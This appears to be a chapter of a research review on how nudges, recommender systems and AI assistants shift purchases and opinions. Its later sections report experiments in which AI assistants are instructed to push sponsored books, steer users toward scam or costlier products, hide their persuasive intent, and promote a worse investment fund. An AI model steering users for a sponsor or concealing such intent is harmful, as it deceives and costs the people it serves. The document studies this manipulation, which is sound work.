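Trials free of publication bias are better evidence than published trials with any statistical correction for it. For *RCTs to Scale* (2020), DellaVigna and Linos obtained the results of every trial, published or not, that two American nudge units ran between 2015 and July 2019. A nudge unit is a team that designs and tests nudges for government agencies. The main analysis covers 126 trials with 243 nudges and more than 23 million people. Most of the nudges were changes to letters, emails and other official messages, such as a postcard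 from a city encouraging people to repair their homes.

On average, these nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by 1.4 percentage points, from 17.2%. In 26 comparable trials from academic journals, the average increase was 8.7 points, from 26.0%. The median group that received a nudge had 484 people in the journal trials and 10,006 in the units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that researchers publish only about one in ten of the trials that find no significant result, and correcting for this reduces the journal average to 3.2 points. The journal trials also used face-to-face contact and changes to the choice itself more often, which explains some of the gap.

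The 8.7-point average also contained errors. Its three largest effects came from a Swedish supermarket where someone dressed as an employee spoke to shoppers about organic bananas. Telling shoppers that organic bananas cost no more than others apparently raised the organic share of banana sales from 25% to 76%. But the study compared these sales with the previous week's, not with sales to a randomly chosen group of shoppers. After Uri and colleagues raised this and other problems, DellaVigna and Linos rechecked the largest effects and revised the average to 6.4 points, still more than four times the units' figure.

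These estimates give very different results in the shopping example, where users make 5 billion advised purchases a year and each changed purchase costs the buyer $3. The figures in the table are for a case in which a quarter of buyers would choose the favoured product anyway and the tilt applies to every purchase.

| Estimate | Shift in choice | Changed purchases a year | Buyers' yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
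| Mertens and co-authors, d = 0.43 | 17.1 points | 855 million | $2.6 billion |
| Journal trials, original average | 8.7 points | 435 million | $1.3 billion |
| Journal trials, revised average | 6.4 points | 320 million | $1.0 billion |
| Maier and colleagues, most precise results, d = 0.11 | 3.9 points | 195 million | $0.6 billion |
| Maier and colleagues, all results, d = 0.04 | 1.4 points | 70 million | $0.2 billion |
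| Nudge units | 1.4 points | 70 million | $0.2 billion |
| Szaszi and colleagues, lowest estimate, d = −0.01 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The nudge units' 1.4 points is the best available guide to the effect of a slight tilt in wording, because it comes from complete records of what people did. DellaVigna and Linos think it understates what behavioural science can achieve, because it averages over every version tried, while an organisation can adopt the most successful one, and because the units could rarely change defaults. But people tend to guess too high. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the units' average, the median forecast was 4 points, though people who worked on nudges professionally came close with 1.95. People who know mainly the published research may overestimate the effect of AI advice for the same reason.

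### Defaults over time

Defaults are the strongest case for small changes in choice architecture, and Szaszi and colleagues exempt them from their doubts about such changes. But the effects of defaults vary a lot. In one trial that Uri and colleagues describe, 39% of economists travelling to a conference paid a carbon fee when they had to opt in, compared with 44% when they had to opt out.

The effects on retirement saving are much larger, at least early on. Under automatic enrolment, part of an employee's pay goes into a retirement account unless she opts out. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, report that at one American firm automatic enrolment raised the share of new employees saving in their fourth month by 72 percentage points. Under automatic escalation, the saving rate then rises each year, by 1% of income at the firms they studied, unless the employee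 opts out.

Choi and colleagues followed these effects for five years at nine firms that introduced one or both policies between 2005 and 2011. The policies applied only to new staff, so the researchers compared 62,430 people who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before. They calculated how much each person had kept in the retirement system when they left the job, and converted it into the constant saving rate that would have produced the same amount.

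The full calculation implies that the policies raised saving by an average of 0.6% of income, compared with 2.6% in a projection from the first year alone, of the kind that earlier studies suggested. Automatic enrolment alone added 0.6% of income, escalation on top of existing enrolment added 0.2%, and the two together added 0.8%. NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving* (2024), which summarises an earlier version of the research, gives 0.3% for escalation.

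Part of the early effect disappeared because employees who had not been enrolled by default often joined later or raised their contributions. At one firm with a default rate of 5%, the gap in total contributions between the two groups fell from 2.3% of income at the opt-out deadline to 0.6% by the end of the first year. The default also seems to have led some employees to save less than they would otherwise have chosen to.

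Opting out mattered most for automatic increases in savings contributions. Earlier research had suggested that about 85% of employees accept these increases when they are the default, but across 21 firms, Choi and colleagues found that 43% accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third.

Job changes caused much of the remaining reduction in the default's effect. Depending on the firm, 43% to 90% of new employees left within five years, some before the default took effect. At most of the firms, the employer's contributions became fully the employee's only after three to five years, so those who left earlier lost some or all of them. Departing employees withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts as cash. Employers could close accounts holding less than $1,000 and send the owner a check, and automatic enrolment had created many such accounts.

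Nine firms is a small sample, and the calculation assumes that people who leave behave the same way in similar jobs. When Choi and colleagues used the higher acceptance rates for escalation reported by the investment company Vanguard, the combined effect of the two policies rose only from 0.8% to 1.1% of income.

In the persistence formula, influence fades among the people who received it. Here, much of the effect was lost because people who had not received the influence reached a similar position later. A tilt in advice can lose its effect in the same way. If an assistant persuades someone to try a supplement that she would have tried next month anyway, its lasting effect is one extra month of supplements. If it persuades her to buy a vacuum cleaner, the effect does not fade this way, because she has already paid for it.

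A default's effect can fade a great deal and still matter. On a salary of $40,000, 0.6% of income is $240 a year, or 80 times the $3 loss in the shopping example. The savings default was meant to help, but one that quietly cost people that much would seriously harm them.

### Mild and aggressive pressure

Concern about everyday steering assumes that people resist influence less when they hardly notice it. Experiments on dark patterns, which are interfaces designed to confuse or manipulate users, come closest to testing this. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered American adults a paid data-protection plan and varied how hard it was to refuse. The control group could simply accept or decline. The mild version marked acceptance as recommended and put refusal behind a button for other options. The aggressive version added a confusingly worded question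 and screens of information that people had to sit through before they could refuse.

In the control group, 11.3% accepted the plan, compared with 25.8% under mild pressure and 41.9% under aggressive pressure. The persuasion rates were 16% for mild pressure and 34% for aggressive pressure. Aggressive pressure provoked a strong backlash and left people noticeably more annoyed, while mild pressure did not. Less educated participants were more susceptible to mild pressure than well-educated ones.

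Mild pressure avoided the backlash but produced only about half as many extra sign-ups as the aggressive version, which worked on the spot even though it annoyed people. Mild pressure could still be the better strategy for a company that deals with the same customers every week, since annoyed customers may leave. The experiment could not test this because it covered only a single encounter. It also varied how much pressure the interface applied, but not whether people could see it, as the word "recommended" was in plain view.

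Awareness seems to give only partial protection. University of Chicago's *Designed to Deceive* describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people signed up for a mock streaming service. Some faced a highlighted "accept" button, extra steps before they could refuse, or repeated requests after they had refused. These designs significantly increased the number who agreed to personalised advertising, even among people the researchers had told to protect their privacy. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, an October 2026 review, also reports that telling people about a nudge does not make them less susceptible to it.

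Evidence that nudges work about as well when people know about them weakens one argument for ranking everyday steering above open persuasion. If that finding holds, hiding a tilt adds little to its immediate effect and mainly protects it from later exposure. The evidence also suggests that a label disclosing a sponsored recommendation may do less for the user who reads it than the label's supporters hope.

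### From forms and letters to a conversation

An assistant that only gives advice rarely sets a default in the strict sense, since the user still has to buy the vacuum cleaner herself. Its answers are closer to the nudge units' letters, which had an average effect of 1.4 points. But if an assistant also carries out tasks, such as filling a shopping basket or renewing an insurance policy unless the user objects, its choice is the default, and the evidence on savings plans becomes more relevant. The user may also be slower to catch up than the employees were if she relies on the same assistant to tell her whether to switch.

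Other features of these trials carry over less well to AI advice. A city's postcard arrives unasked, and many people probably throw it away. Someone who asks an assistant for advice wants an answer and is often about to act on it. The postcard also gives everyone the same message, while an assistant can fit its reasons to what the user has just said about her flat and her dog. These differences could make the effect of a tilt in AI advice larger than 1.4 points. But the user can also ask the assistant why it recommended one model, which she can't do with a postcard, or check with a rival assistant, and this could make the effect smaller. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions*, note that even among the settings already studied, a nudge can be highly effective in some conditions and ineffective in others, so only trials of AI advice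 can show how large the effect of a tilt is.

*Emotion Beyond Bias* also reports that a nudge's effect depends on whether the person already wanted the option. If that holds for AI advice, the largest shifts will tend to be between products the user likes about equally, where a changed choice harms her least. Multiplying a large shift from one study by a large loss from another would then overstate the harm. Health advice may be an exception, because a user can like two remedies equally even though only one works.

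Open political persuasion can have much larger effects per encounter. In the study by Velez and colleagues, one open conversation raised stated support for a basic income by 21 points, which is 15 times the average effect in the nudge units' trials. Those trials measured what people did, not what they said. If the two measures are nonetheless treated as equivalent, 15 nudged decisions would change as many choices per person as the one conversation changed answers. A user who consults an assistant about 50 purchases a year reaches 15 in under four months.

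## Platform studies of rankings and recommendations

Recommender systems are the closest large-scale precedent for AI advice because they influence people every time they open a shopping site, a streaming service or a social media feed. Each selection is small and depends on the user's past behaviour, and users often fail to notice the influence even when a label discloses it. Amazon labels its sponsored search results, but *Sponsored is the New Organic* (2024) cites a survey in which almost half of Amazon's shoppers could not tell these from ordinary results.

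Li and colleagues describe a loop shared by recommendation feeds and AI assistants. The service observes what a person does, infers something about her, adapts what it presents and observes her response. A feed relies mostly on clicks and selects from existing items, whereas a user can tell an assistant her worries in her own words, and it can write a new answer to her latest objection. Li and colleagues hypothesize that this makes the loop tighter for assistants. If they are right, estimates based on feeds may understate the effects of assistants.

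Users notice little of how platforms rank either political posts or everyday products such as vacuum cleaners. Studies of the two can therefore be used to compare political and everyday subjects, but they are a poor guide to open persuasion.

### Influence and prediction

A good recommender predicts what people want, so many people who follow its suggestions would have found the same thing anyway. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, give the example of someone who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. She may have been about to search for a hat already, so counting every such click as caused by the recommender exaggerates its influence.

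The cleanest way to measure how many clicks recommendations cause is to hide them from a random group of users. Sharma, Hofman and Watts had only browsing logs, from 2.1 million people over nine months, so they looked for events that resembled an experiment. They found more than 4,000 products whose pages had a sudden burst of visitors while direct visits to the products recommended on those pages stayed roughly constant. Since interest in the recommended products had not risen, the recommendations must have caused the extra clicks.

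Suppose a page for gloves normally gets 100 visits and 12 clicks on recommended products a day. One day it gets 1,100 visits and 42 clicks. The 1,000 extra visits brought 30 extra clicks, so the recommendations cause a click on 3% of visits. On a normal day they cause 3 of the 12 clicks, and the other 9 would have happened anyway.

These invented numbers match the study's main estimates, a causal rate of about 3% and a causal share of about a quarter. Clicks on recommendations made up roughly 30% of page views on Amazon, but by these estimates the recommendations caused only about 8%. The researchers consider even that an upper bound, because people would search harder if all recommendations disappeared. A randomised experiment they cite gave a similar result. A Latin American shopping site hid its recommendations from some of 600,000 users for a month and found that the recommendations increased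 page views per user by 5% to 9%.

The logs did not identify purchases, and the method covered only the "Customers who bought this also bought" links, which Amazon did not personalise. Still, the difference between 30% and 8% suggests that the influence of AI advice could easily be overestimated. If 60% of users buy the vacuum cleaner that an assistant puts first, the assistant may have changed far fewer than 60% of the purchases.

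### Hotels, songs, films and Amazon's own brands

Rankings present the same problem, because a site usually puts its best offers first. The travel site Expedia showed some users hotels in random order, so a hotel's position was no longer linked to its quality. Using these data, Raluca Ursu of New York University found that a higher position made people more likely to look at a hotel but did not directly affect whether they bought, according to *Do we really buy those ‘Top-Rated’ deals when we shop online?*, a summary by the journal publisher INFORMS.

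A ranking can shift many sales just by changing which options people look at. Suppose 20 in 100 users open the page of the hotel at the top of a list, and 10 open the page of an equally good hotel lower down. If a tenth of the visitors to each page book a room, the top hotel gets twice as many bookings, even though nobody likes it better. An assistant that names four vacuum cleaners out of several hundred narrows attention further than a long list of hotels does. Layout can also shift attention. According to *Design of Search Engine Services*, when Google displayed its own flight search box, clicks on paid advertisements increased by more than half and clicks on unpaid results fell by about the same number.

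Recommendations can also change what a product seems to be worth. In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, Gedas Adomavicius and co-authors ran three experiments with digital songs. An article by the researchers, reposted on The Lowdown Blog (2018), gives a total of 169 participants, all college students. The students saw star ratings that supposedly predicted how much they would like each song, then said how much they would pay for it. In one experiment the ratings were random, and in another they came from a real recommender with errors added on purpose. In the third, students had to listen to a sample before naming a price. The ratings influenced how much students were willing to pay in all three experiments.

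Carlson School's *How Virtual Recommendations Shape Your Music Preferences* (2015) reports that each extra star raised what people would pay for a song by 10% to 15%, or 10 to 15 cents on a one-dollar song. That is a large effect for an arbitrary rating, and it persisted even after people heard the song. But people have little idea what a song should cost, so the effect may be smaller for products like vacuum cleaners, where buyers can compare prices. A shop that charges everyone the same price also can't collect the extra amount each customer would be willing to pay.

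The experiments with songs took place in a laboratory, but Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, studied a live service through the viewing records of two million American Netflix users. They built a statistical model of what each person would watch on a given day. With it, they estimated that viewing would fall by 4% if Netflix replaced its recommender with the kind of system it used a decade earlier, by 12% with a list of popular titles and by 16% with random suggestions.

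By this estimate, 84% of viewing would still happen if recommendations were random. Recommendations influence what people watch more easily than whether they watch. In the model, recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that she watches it, though that chance is usually tiny to begin with because about 7,000 titles are available. The researchers also compared users who receive a recommendation for a title with average users who don't. They attributed 51% of the gap in viewing to the first group's existing tastes, 42% to the recommender picking people who respond strongly to the recommendation, and 7% to exposure alone.

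Crude steering that pushes one product at everyone would rely on that last 7%. An assistant that knows about the flat and the dog could do better by pushing the product only at people who are likely to respond, though these are often the people it suits.

The Netflix estimates assume that recommendations vary roughly at random once the model accounts for what the recommender knows about each user. The model's predictions of how viewers switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of a separate randomised experiment, which gives this assumption some support. Most of the researchers worked for Netflix and hold a financial stake in it. The researchers also decline to say how much the recommendations benefit viewers, and watching 16% more television does not necessarily make someone 16% better off. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) explains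 that the system optimises for signals such as plays and thumbs-up ratings because these predict whether subscribers will stay.

In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay recorded what a panel of shoppers saw and found that Amazon ranks its own brands above similar products. The advantage was 30% to 60% as large as the one Amazon gives to sponsored products. In a field experiment, *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (2025), the same economists measured consumer surplus, the difference between what purchases are worth to buyers and what they pay. Removing Amazon's brands reduced consumer surplus by 5.4%. Moving them down the search results did not increase it, because some shoppers prefer these brands and benefit from finding them near the top.

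Applied to the shopping example, this tilt changes what people buy, but the average loss per changed purchase is close to zero instead of $3. The result may not hold for a seller that pays for first place because its product would never rank first on merit.

### Political feeds

During the 2020 American election, Meta and a group of academics ran large experiments on Facebook and Instagram. One replaced the usual algorithmic feed with a chronological one that showed the newest posts first. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the change substantially altered the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

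Another of the experiments tested whether people become more extreme when they mostly hear from their own side. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, followed 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, the treatment group saw fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. These sources supplied 36% of what the treatment group saw, compared with 54% in the control group. The researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, opinions of the candidates and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

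The treatment was weaker than it sounds. Explicitly political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median American user saw on Facebook. Neutral sources also mostly replaced the like-minded ones, so the treatment group saw only a little more from the other side.

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, a balanced recommender offered two videos from each side of the debate, while a slanted one offered three that agreed with the last video and one that didn't. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

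The slanted recommender changed what people watched but barely changed their opinions. It raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered that share among conservatives by 12. Most of the effects on opinion were indistinguishable from zero, and the largest clear effect was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, the researchers chose the videos themselves and made some sequences increasingly extreme, but they again found no substantial effect on attitudes.

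This is less surprising given that each person made only four choices, so a shift of 6 to 12 percentage points replaced between a quarter and a half of one video. Opinions in these experiments could change, since moderates who started with a conservative video ended up with different views from those who started with a liberal one. The slanted recommender didn't change people's viewing enough to have a similar effect.

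Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find political effects. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), which *Science* published in 2025 under a different title, focused on a narrower kind of content, posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. A browser extension used a language model to identify these posts in each participant's feed, then moved them down for some people and added more of them for others. The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with the feeds unchanged for the first three, and 1,256 people completed it.

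Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. Hardly anyone would notice such a change in themselves, and 74% of all participants, including the control groups, reported no impact on their experience of X. The estimates are imprecise, and the warming could be anything from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

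The researchers compare the effects with about three years of rising hostility between American parties. The comparison fairly conveys their size, but the three-year change lasted, and the final survey came too soon, only a day after the experiment ended, to show whether the effects would. Changes in anger and sadness, which appeared in surveys inside the feed, were already undetectable by then.

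Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own algorithm instead of one they had designed. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks. Because X let users choose between the two feeds, the researchers could study switches in both directions.

Switching to the algorithmic feed moved opinions to the right. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. The unrounded difference of 5.5 points gives a persuasion rate of about 7%. Negative views of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rose by 7.4 points. An index of all the policy and current-events questions shifted by 0.12 standard deviations. Party identification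 and dislike of the other party did not change.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, and a small sample can't explain this, because that part of the experiment had three times as many people. The researchers suggest that the difference comes from the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists, whose posts then appeared in the chronological feed too. The share of posts by conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people the experiment had switched to the algorithm than for those who had never switched.

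This explanation is plausible but not certain. Only a quarter of users had chosen the chronological feed before the study, and they may differ from the rest in ways that make them easier to influence. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics did not remove the difference, but the researchers did not measure traits such as a desire for control. The effect also seems to come from Republicans and independents, since Democrats hardly moved.

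### A few weeks for some, or years for everyone

Critics of the null results argue that changing the feed of a few thousand people for a few weeks cannot show how years of the same feed have affected a whole country. The X study is the best evidence for this objection. Almost everyone in the Meta experiments had used the algorithm for years. If its effects persist after it is removed, removing it for three months would change little, even if those effects were large.

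In *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, Paul reports that researchers who found that YouTube rarely amplifies extreme videos still warned that a low rate could do damage across so many users and over time. About 247 million Americans use YouTube regularly, so harm to one user in 1,000 would affect about 247,000 people. An experiment with 8,883 participants would include about nine such users.

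An experiment on some users also misses changes that reach everyone. If politicians adopt an angrier style because feeds reward it, both the treatment and control groups hear them, so comparing the groups does not reveal the effect of that change. Similarly, when Farronato and colleagues estimated the cost of removing Amazon's brands, about a tenth of it came from other sellers raising their prices, which an experiment on a few shoppers would not have caused.

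Liu and colleagues reply that short exposures often change opinions. They reviewed a decade of comparable experiments in the journal that published theirs and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. Many of those experiments had strong effects, so they argue that 23 minutes should have been enough to show at least the beginning of an effect. The reply is only partly convincing, since a message designed to persuade is a stronger treatment than a slightly different mix of videos. But it counts against the popular claim that YouTube's recommendations radicalise people on a large scale. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out slow effects or effects on a few vulnerable people.

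The persistence formula shows how strongly the objection depends on shifts in opinion lasting. Suppose that three months of a tilted feed shift opinions by 0.05 standard deviations, which Nyhan and colleagues could not have ruled out. If 95% of the shift survives each following three months, years of exposure would build it up toward a full standard deviation, which would transform a country's politics. If 40% survives, the total never exceeds about 0.08. People go on following the same accounts, which is a reason to expect some persistence, but neither X study measured how long the change in attitudes lasted after the treatment stopped.

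The same objection applies to commercial studies, though people raise it less often. The Latin American shopping experiment lasted a month, and Expedia's users saw results in random order for a single search. If years of recommendations teach people to like certain brands, these studies would not detect that either.

### Purchases and opinions compared

Recommendations appear to move clicks far more easily than opinions. On Amazon, a page of recommendations caused about three extra clicks per 100 visits. On X, the algorithm raised the share of conservative posts by 2.9 percentage points. If participants saw 158 posts a day, the average in the reranking study, that comes to about 220 extra conservative posts per person over seven weeks. After those seven weeks, 5.5 people in 100 gave a different answer about the Trump investigations. Per exposure, meaning one page of recommendations or one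 extra post, the effect on clicks is more than 100 times as large as the effect on opinions. Participants may have read far fewer posts, but even with a fifth as many the ratio would be above 20.

However, a click takes almost no effort and commits nobody to anything. The X study measured behaviour and opinion in the same people and in the same unit, and the two effects were nearly the same size. Switching to the algorithm raised engagement with the platform by 0.14 standard deviations and shifted political opinions by 0.12. On the copy of YouTube, by contrast, people's viewing changed but their opinions mostly did not.

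The outcomes that matter most are money lost and votes changed, and the studies measure neither well. The commercial studies mainly measure page views, viewing and the prices students offered for songs. The political ones rely on survey answers. Gauthier and colleagues mention an experiment in which people left Facebook altogether before the 2020 election. Leaving reduced participants' reported net vote for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

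The studies also differ in the size of the change they test. The Netflix model compares a personalised system with random suggestions, while the Facebook experiment removed about a third of one type of post from otherwise unchanged feeds. A commercial experiment that made such a small change might also find no effect. The null results contradict the positive ones less sharply than they seem to, because the Facebook data could not rule out an effect just under the 0.12 standard deviations that Gauthier and colleagues found.

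Companies have also spent two decades tuning recommender systems to increase clicks, viewing and sales, so the political effects in the Meta experiments would have been by-products. Larger effects on clicks than on opinions may therefore partly reflect what the engineers were trying to change. A ranking system tuned for years to shift votes might have considerably larger political effects than these feeds did.

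## Experiments on AI advice about purchases and money

An AI assistant can both put a product at the top of a page and argue for it, while a recommender system can only do the first. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured placement and argument separately.

### The e-book experiment

In the study, 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books each browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles, with an average price of $7.40, and picked one to receive afterward. The software secretly chose a random fifth of the displayed books to count as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better or worse than the rest on average. Without any promotion, people would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

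One group used an ordinary search page with ten results, the first two of them sponsored. Everyone else chatted with an assistant that ran on one of five models, two Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2) and three American (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5). For each query, the assistant retrieved five books and put the sponsored one first. It described every book neutrally in one chat group and had instructions to persuade people to take the sponsored book in the other three. One of those three groups also received a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels, and in another the assistant had instructions to hide its intent.

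| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Persuasion rate, compared with search | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | – | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 6% | 3.6% |
| Chat, active persuasion | 61.2% | 50% | 17.9% |
| Chat, active persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 43% | 35.1% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 24% | 9.5% |

Salvi and colleagues use "persuasion rate" for the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The rates in the table instead follow DellaVigna and Gentzkow's definition, which counts only people who would not have chosen one anyway. Active persuasion raised the share who chose a sponsored book by 38.8 percentage points over search. In the search group, 77.6% had chosen an unsponsored book, so the rate is 38.8/77.6 = 50%, or half of the people the assistant could have won over. The five models did not differ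 significantly.

Placing the sponsored books in a neutral chat instead of search raised their share of choices by only 4.4 points, which could easily be chance. The share in the neutral chat was 6.8 points above the 20% expected without promotion, with a margin of error from 2.5 to 11.2 points. This is the experiment's closest measure of a slight tilt, and even the low end is above the 1.4 points that the American nudge units averaged. But the participants were choosing a free book from titles they may never have heard of, and people with a firm preference would probably be harder to sway.

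The active persuasion was substantial. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average than those of other books, and nearly all the sponsored descriptions used superlatives or emotional language. The assistant also played down the alternatives, by adding caveats or describing them so flatly that users had no reason to read on. People were more likely to choose the sponsored book when the assistant played down the alternatives more. Extra praise was not linked to their choices, but almost every sponsored book received it, so there was little variation to study. The models chose their tactics in response to each user, so these patterns may not be causal. If they are, someone who checks an assistant's advice only for exaggerated praise will miss much of the steering.

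### The price of hiding

Active persuasion beat the neutral chat by 34.4 points, but concealing the intent to persuade reduced that lead by 20.5 points, or about 60%. To hide their intent, the models described the unsponsored books more fully and relied about half as much on telling users that the sponsored book suited their tastes.

Open persuasion about an everyday purchase was stronger than hidden persuasion, at 55.5% against 40.7%. This fits poorly with the argument that everyday steering is powerful because users don't resist what they don't notice. The labels did not significantly reduce the assistant's influence, so there was little resistance for concealment to prevent. The comparison between these two groups is sound because both took part in the same study in February 2026. Comparisons with the other three groups are a little weaker because those people took part in January.

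Concealment made participants less likely to suspect bias, with 14.6% reporting some under concealed persuasion compared with 22.3% under active persuasion. The detection score is the proportion of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if the participant reported no bias. The published scores imply that 10% to 12% reported bias in the two placement groups, where those who did were mostly guessing which books were promoted. Concealed persuasion thus aroused only slightly more suspicion than a neutral list. The labelled group's score is harder to interpret, because participants could see that a book was sponsored without concluding that the assistant's advice was biased.

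After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction, since people who had only given in to pressure should have been more likely to take the cash. About two-thirds of the participants took the dollar even though the books typically sold for $7, so most can't have cared much which book they had picked. If the persuaded group valued their books about as much as everyone else did, the average loss per changed choice was close to zero.

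The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and offered the same choice again. The share keeping the promoted book fell by 1.2 percentage points in the search group, 3.2 in the neutral chat group and about 5 in each of the persuasion groups, including the one that had seen labels all along. Only about 35% had kept the book at first, so a fall of 5 points means roughly one in seven of them changed their minds.

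### Imaginary purchases and woven-in advertisements

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) was an earlier proof of concept. Participants made an imaginary purchase after talking to a shopping assistant based on GPT-4, which asked about their preferences and subtly favoured one of two products. It was instructed not to lie. About 36% of people would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product. That figure compares steering towards one product with steering towards the other, so the effect of steering in one direction compared with neutral advice is probably nearer 18 percentage points.

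In the same experiment, 39% of participants did not notice the steering. The effect was larger among them but also significant among the 61% who noticed. This fits the weak effect of the labels in the e-book experiment, though people who notice steering may differ from those who don't in other ways that affect their choices.

Unlike those two experiments, the financial half of the study by Sabour and colleagues included products that were clearly bad for the buyer. Participants helped an imaginary shopper choose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine or an online clothes shop. Of the four options, one suited the shopper, one showed signs of being a scam, one exceeded the budget, and one had a low starting price but a subscription that made it cost more in the end. Participants rated the options before and after talking to a GPT-4o agent for at least ten turns.

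In the financial half of the study, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative agent and 28.3% with the neutral one, a difference of 33 points. The figures in the paper's abstract are 62.3% and 35.8%, a difference of 27 points. In the personal dilemmas, which concerned low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work, the difference was 29.5 points. The harmful options in those dilemmas were withdrawing, venting and self-blame. The effect was therefore about the same size in both halves, although people made more harmful switches in the financial half with either agent.

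Giving the manipulative agents a list of established psychological tactics did not make them more harmful. An instruction to pursue a hidden aim was enough to cause the harm, so a seller would not need expertise in manipulation. In the financial half, 13% of participants with the basic manipulative agent and 29% with the one that had the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive unprompted, compared with 8% and 10% in the personal dilemmas. Steering may be harder to spot in advice about a friend's behaviour than in advice about a product with a price and a specification.

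These percentages may not hold in real life, because the study had only 233 participants across six groups and nobody stood to lose money or a friend. The agents also had each participant's scores on a personality test. Another reason for caution is that people switched to a harmful option in more than a quarter of financial conversations with the neutral agent, which was meant to help them.

Advertising in a chatbot may be less direct than any of this. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that inferred a user's interests from the conversation, picked a relevant product at random and mentioned it in replies about other things. The 179 participants did tasks such as planning meals, writing a story and drafting a cover letter. Some used a version without advertisements, and the other versions mentioned products about eight times per conversation.

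Between 67% and 88% of the people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertisements. About half of the people whose replies carried a "Sponsored" link did not notice it. Participants found replies with unlabelled advertisements more credible and helpful than replies without advertisements, but when they learned about the advertising, they called it manipulative and intrusive.

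The study measured opinions of the chatbot and recorded no purchases. Its closest result to a commercial one is that 27 of the 119 people who received advertisements asked the chatbot about an advertised product. Tang and Shin (2026) add in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that many participants said the AI had affected their decisions. However, people are poor judges of what influenced them, and those who noticed no influence could not have reported any.

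### Choosing the worse fund

It is hard to say whether steering harmed book buyers, because they can reasonably disagree about which book is best. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) designed a choice with a right answer. Investors decided how many of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, then picked one of two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while fund B charged 6 units per purchase and 3%.

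For an investment of x units per period, the final value is proportional to (x − 2) × 0.91 in fund A and (x − 6) × 0.97 in fund B. Someone investing 100 units gets 89.2 from A and 91.2 from B, each multiplied by the same market return, so B is better whatever the market does. Below about 67 units, A is always better. The investors had fixed x before they saw the fees, so one fund was strictly worse for each of them.

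Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. A chatbot based on GPT-5 mini raised this to 87% when instructed to promote the better fund and lowered it to 34% when instructed to promote the worse one. It was more persuasive when promoting the better fund, persuading 65% of those who would otherwise have chosen the worse one, compared with 46% of those it steered the other way. Most investors sent only a few messages, and the most common number was one.

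Some investors learned that the chatbot came from their bank and that another participant, who played the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. They followed its advice just as much as investors who did not know about this conflict of interest. Human advisers working for a commission also steered people, though less strongly. Of the investors they advised, 80% chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it and 49% when the adviser promoted the worse one. Professional financial advisers came closer to the chatbot's effect, at 82% and 38%, but only 200 investors received their advice. Conflicted advice is therefore an old problem, and AI mainly adds the ability to give it to millions of people at almost no cost.

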